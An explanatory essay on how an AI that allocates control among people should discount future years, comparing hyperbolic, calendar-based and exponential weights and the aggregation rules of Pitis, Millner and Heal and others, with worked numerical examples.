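Suppose developers launch an AI in year 0 with the weights 1/(1 + t), where t counts years from the launch and never restarts. In year 50, it gives year 51 a weight 51/52, or about 98%, as large as that of year 50. An identical AI launched in year 50 gives year 51 half the weight of year 50. If the choice is between 10 units of human control in year 50 and 15 in year 51, the older AI values the 15 units at 14.7 and prefers to wait, while the newer one values them at 7.5 and prefers the 10 units now.

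If the newer AI replaces the older one, it abandons its predecessor's projects. If developers replace the AI every year and each successor measures time from its own start, the series of systems behaves like one AI with sliding hyperbolic weights. In the grid example, the year-0 system would prepare the transfer and the year-1 system would cancel it. If the two AIs work side by side, each may spend effort undoing the other's work.

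Developers could make every system count time from the same date. If the weight on each year is 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of years since 2000, every AI working in 2026 would give the next year about 96% of the weight of the present one, whenever it was launched. In 2126 the figure would be 99%. But the choice of date then determines how patient the systems are. Counting from a thousand years ago would make them nearly indifferent between this year and next. Developers at different companies would also have to agree on the date, and an AI that lost track of it would start to disagree with the others.

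Exponential weights keep an AI's plans consistent without a shared reference date. With γ = 0.9, an AI gives next year 90% of this year's weight, whether it started work this morning or fifty years ago. By Strotz's theorem, only exponential weights have this property.

Calendar weights have one advantage for learning. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent with exponential weights has no incentive to explore after a certain point, because the benefits of extra knowledge arrive too late to count. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, it may settle on an inferior option, and its expected loss then grows in proportion to time. An agent that becomes more far-sighted with age can avoid this under certain conditions. However, people may not want an AI to experiment for longer when the experiments affect their own power.

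### Combining people with different time preferences

Averaging people's weights causes reversals because the AI restores everyone's original influence each time it replans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which this leads to the worst available result.

An agent chooses each day between work and play and adds up the values of two objectives. Play earns 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9.

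| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day the table is the same, so it plays again and ends up with the 1.00.

Pitis proves that no formula can fix this as long as the agent's ranking depends only on its current situation. The theorem assumes that each person, and the AI on behalf of the group, maximises an expected value and plans consistently. It also requires that the AI be indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is, that each person's preferences make some difference, and that the method work whatever those preferences are. If discount factors can differ, no method meets all these conditions.

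The proof uses a theorem by John Harsanyi, which implies that the AI's value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. Take two policies that begin with the same action and differ only afterward. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences they will make to the two people, as each will judge them at the next step. The AI can compute the difference to the group in two ways:

- It can let each person discount and then add, which gives w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
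- It can add and then apply the group's own discount factor γ, which gives γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two results must be equal. If the first person is indifferent between the policies, D₁ is 0, and the equation requires γ = γ₂. For another pair of policies, between which the second person is indifferent, the equation requires γ = γ₁. So the two people must have the same discount factor (γ₁ = γ₂).

Unlike Jackson and Yariv's result, this one also covers people with separate streams of benefits.

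Pitis notes that the time inconsistency would disappear if there were one correct discount factor to apply to everyone. In their main version, Heitzig and Potham in effect apply a single factor, γ_r, to everyone, but this gives someone who would much rather have power early no influence over the timing.

### Carrying each person's weight forward

The other solution is to let the AI's ranking depend on what has happened before. Pitis shows that the AI's plans become time-consistent again if it multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor at every step and never resets the weights. The AI only has to store one extra number per objective, rather than its whole history, and people with the same discount factor can share a number.

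Millner and Heal found this rule five years earlier and presented it as the only one that keeps plans consistent. Wei Ma's 2023 correction to their paper gives an example in which another rule also keeps plans consistent, so Millner and Heal's rule is sufficient but not always necessary.

Take Ana and Ben again, with their discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. In year 0 the AI gives them equal influence, and it weights year 2 at 0.757 of year 1. In year 1, their influence is in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, and the next year's weight is

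(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.757

just as in year 0. The 13.5 units in year 2 are therefore still worth more than the 10 units in year 1, and the AI keeps to its plan to wait.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's share of influence | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Weight of next year relative to this year | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

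By year 10 the AI serves Ana almost exclusively. If its objective is a weighted sum of units of control, it will take away up to 357 of Ben's units to give Ana one.

Whether this is fair to Ben depends on what happened earlier. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each twin half. Ada is impatient and spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. If the planner applied the original rule again ten years later, it would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair and to think that Ada should live with her earlier choices. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, whose data often fit a model in which family members' influence shifts in this way.

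Each twin could decide how to use their share, and Ada had the benefit of spending early. Ben's case is comparable only if the AI gave him more power in the early years. If it was working on projects that benefited him and Ana equally, he loses his influence without having received anything extra. Power also differs from money because someone who has lost it may be unable to protect anything else they have. A designer could set a minimum level of power for each person, as a constraint outside the weighted sum.

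The rule is clearly wrong if the discount factors stand for the risk of death, as they might in Heitzig and Potham's variant objective. Suppose Ben's factor is 0.5 because he has a 50% chance of dying each year. If he is still alive in year 10, the AI will give him 1/357 of Ana's weight, although he needs power as much as she does.

The AI should instead put this risk in its model of the world. It can then plan for each combination of survivors and give everyone who is alive full, equal weight. If both Ana and Ben are alive in year 1, taking 10 units each is worth 20 and waiting for 13.5 units each is worth 18.9 after allowing for deaths, so the AI plans to take the 10 units. If only Ana is alive, taking is worth 10 and waiting is worth 12.15, so it plans to wait. When year 1 arrives, the AI has no reason to change the plan in either case.

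### New people and changing preferences

An AI that works for decades will serve people who were not born when it started. Millner and Heal describe a welfare measure that can include these people and remain time-consistent. It discounts each person's benefits from that person's birth, then adds up everyone's lifetime totals.

The designer must decide in advance how much weight people born in each year will get. If Cara is born in year 10 with a weight of 1, she counts for almost three times as much as Ana, whose weight has fallen to 0.35 by then. If starting weights also fall by 10% a year, Cara starts at 0.35, the same as Ana. Either choice gives consistent plans, so the designer must choose between them on other grounds. The measure leaves out living people's opinions about how much later generations matter, and Millner and Heal doubt that real groups would accept this.

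Pitis raises a more general objection to consistency, which is that it makes the first planner's preferences decisive forever. If people's preferences change, an AI that carries the original weights forward goes on serving the old ones. Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the AI updates a person's influence y by the rule

y ← m · y · γ_i/γ + (1 − m) · w

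where γ_i is the person's discount factor, γ is the group's, and w is the influence the person would have if the AI started afresh. The parameter m sets how much the past matters. With m = 1 the AI carries influence forward in full, and with m = 0 it resets everyone at every step.

Pitis computes the effect of this in the work-and-play example if the agent's preferences shift over the first ten steps until it values playing only once every ten steps.

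| m | Best behaviour | Value to the first planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With m = 0.9, the first planner gets 97% of the best possible value, and the agent still adapts to the new preferences fairly soon.

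With m = 0.9, Ben's influence doesn't vanish. If the group's factor is 0.9, it settles at a fifth of Ana's. In year 1, the AI weights year 2 at 0.75, close to the 0.757 it used when it made its plan. It therefore abandons its plan to wait only if the later option is worth between 13.2 and 13.3 units. If it reset their influence completely, it would abandon the plan for any value between 13.2 and 14.3 units.

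Pitis's theorem does not determine the group's factor, and Pitis regards the choice as an open ethical question. The choice doesn't affect which plan the AI prefers from a given starting point when the AI carries weights forward in full, but it does under historical discounting. There, if the group's factor were 1 instead of 0.9, Ben's share of the total influence would settle at 26% instead of 17%.

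Historical discounting also never fully removes the inconsistency. Once Ben's influence has settled, the AI's weights are again sliding and non-exponential. Suppose it can secure 10 units next year or a larger amount the year after. If the larger amount is between 11.6 and 12 units, the AI will plan to wait for it but later take the 10 units instead.
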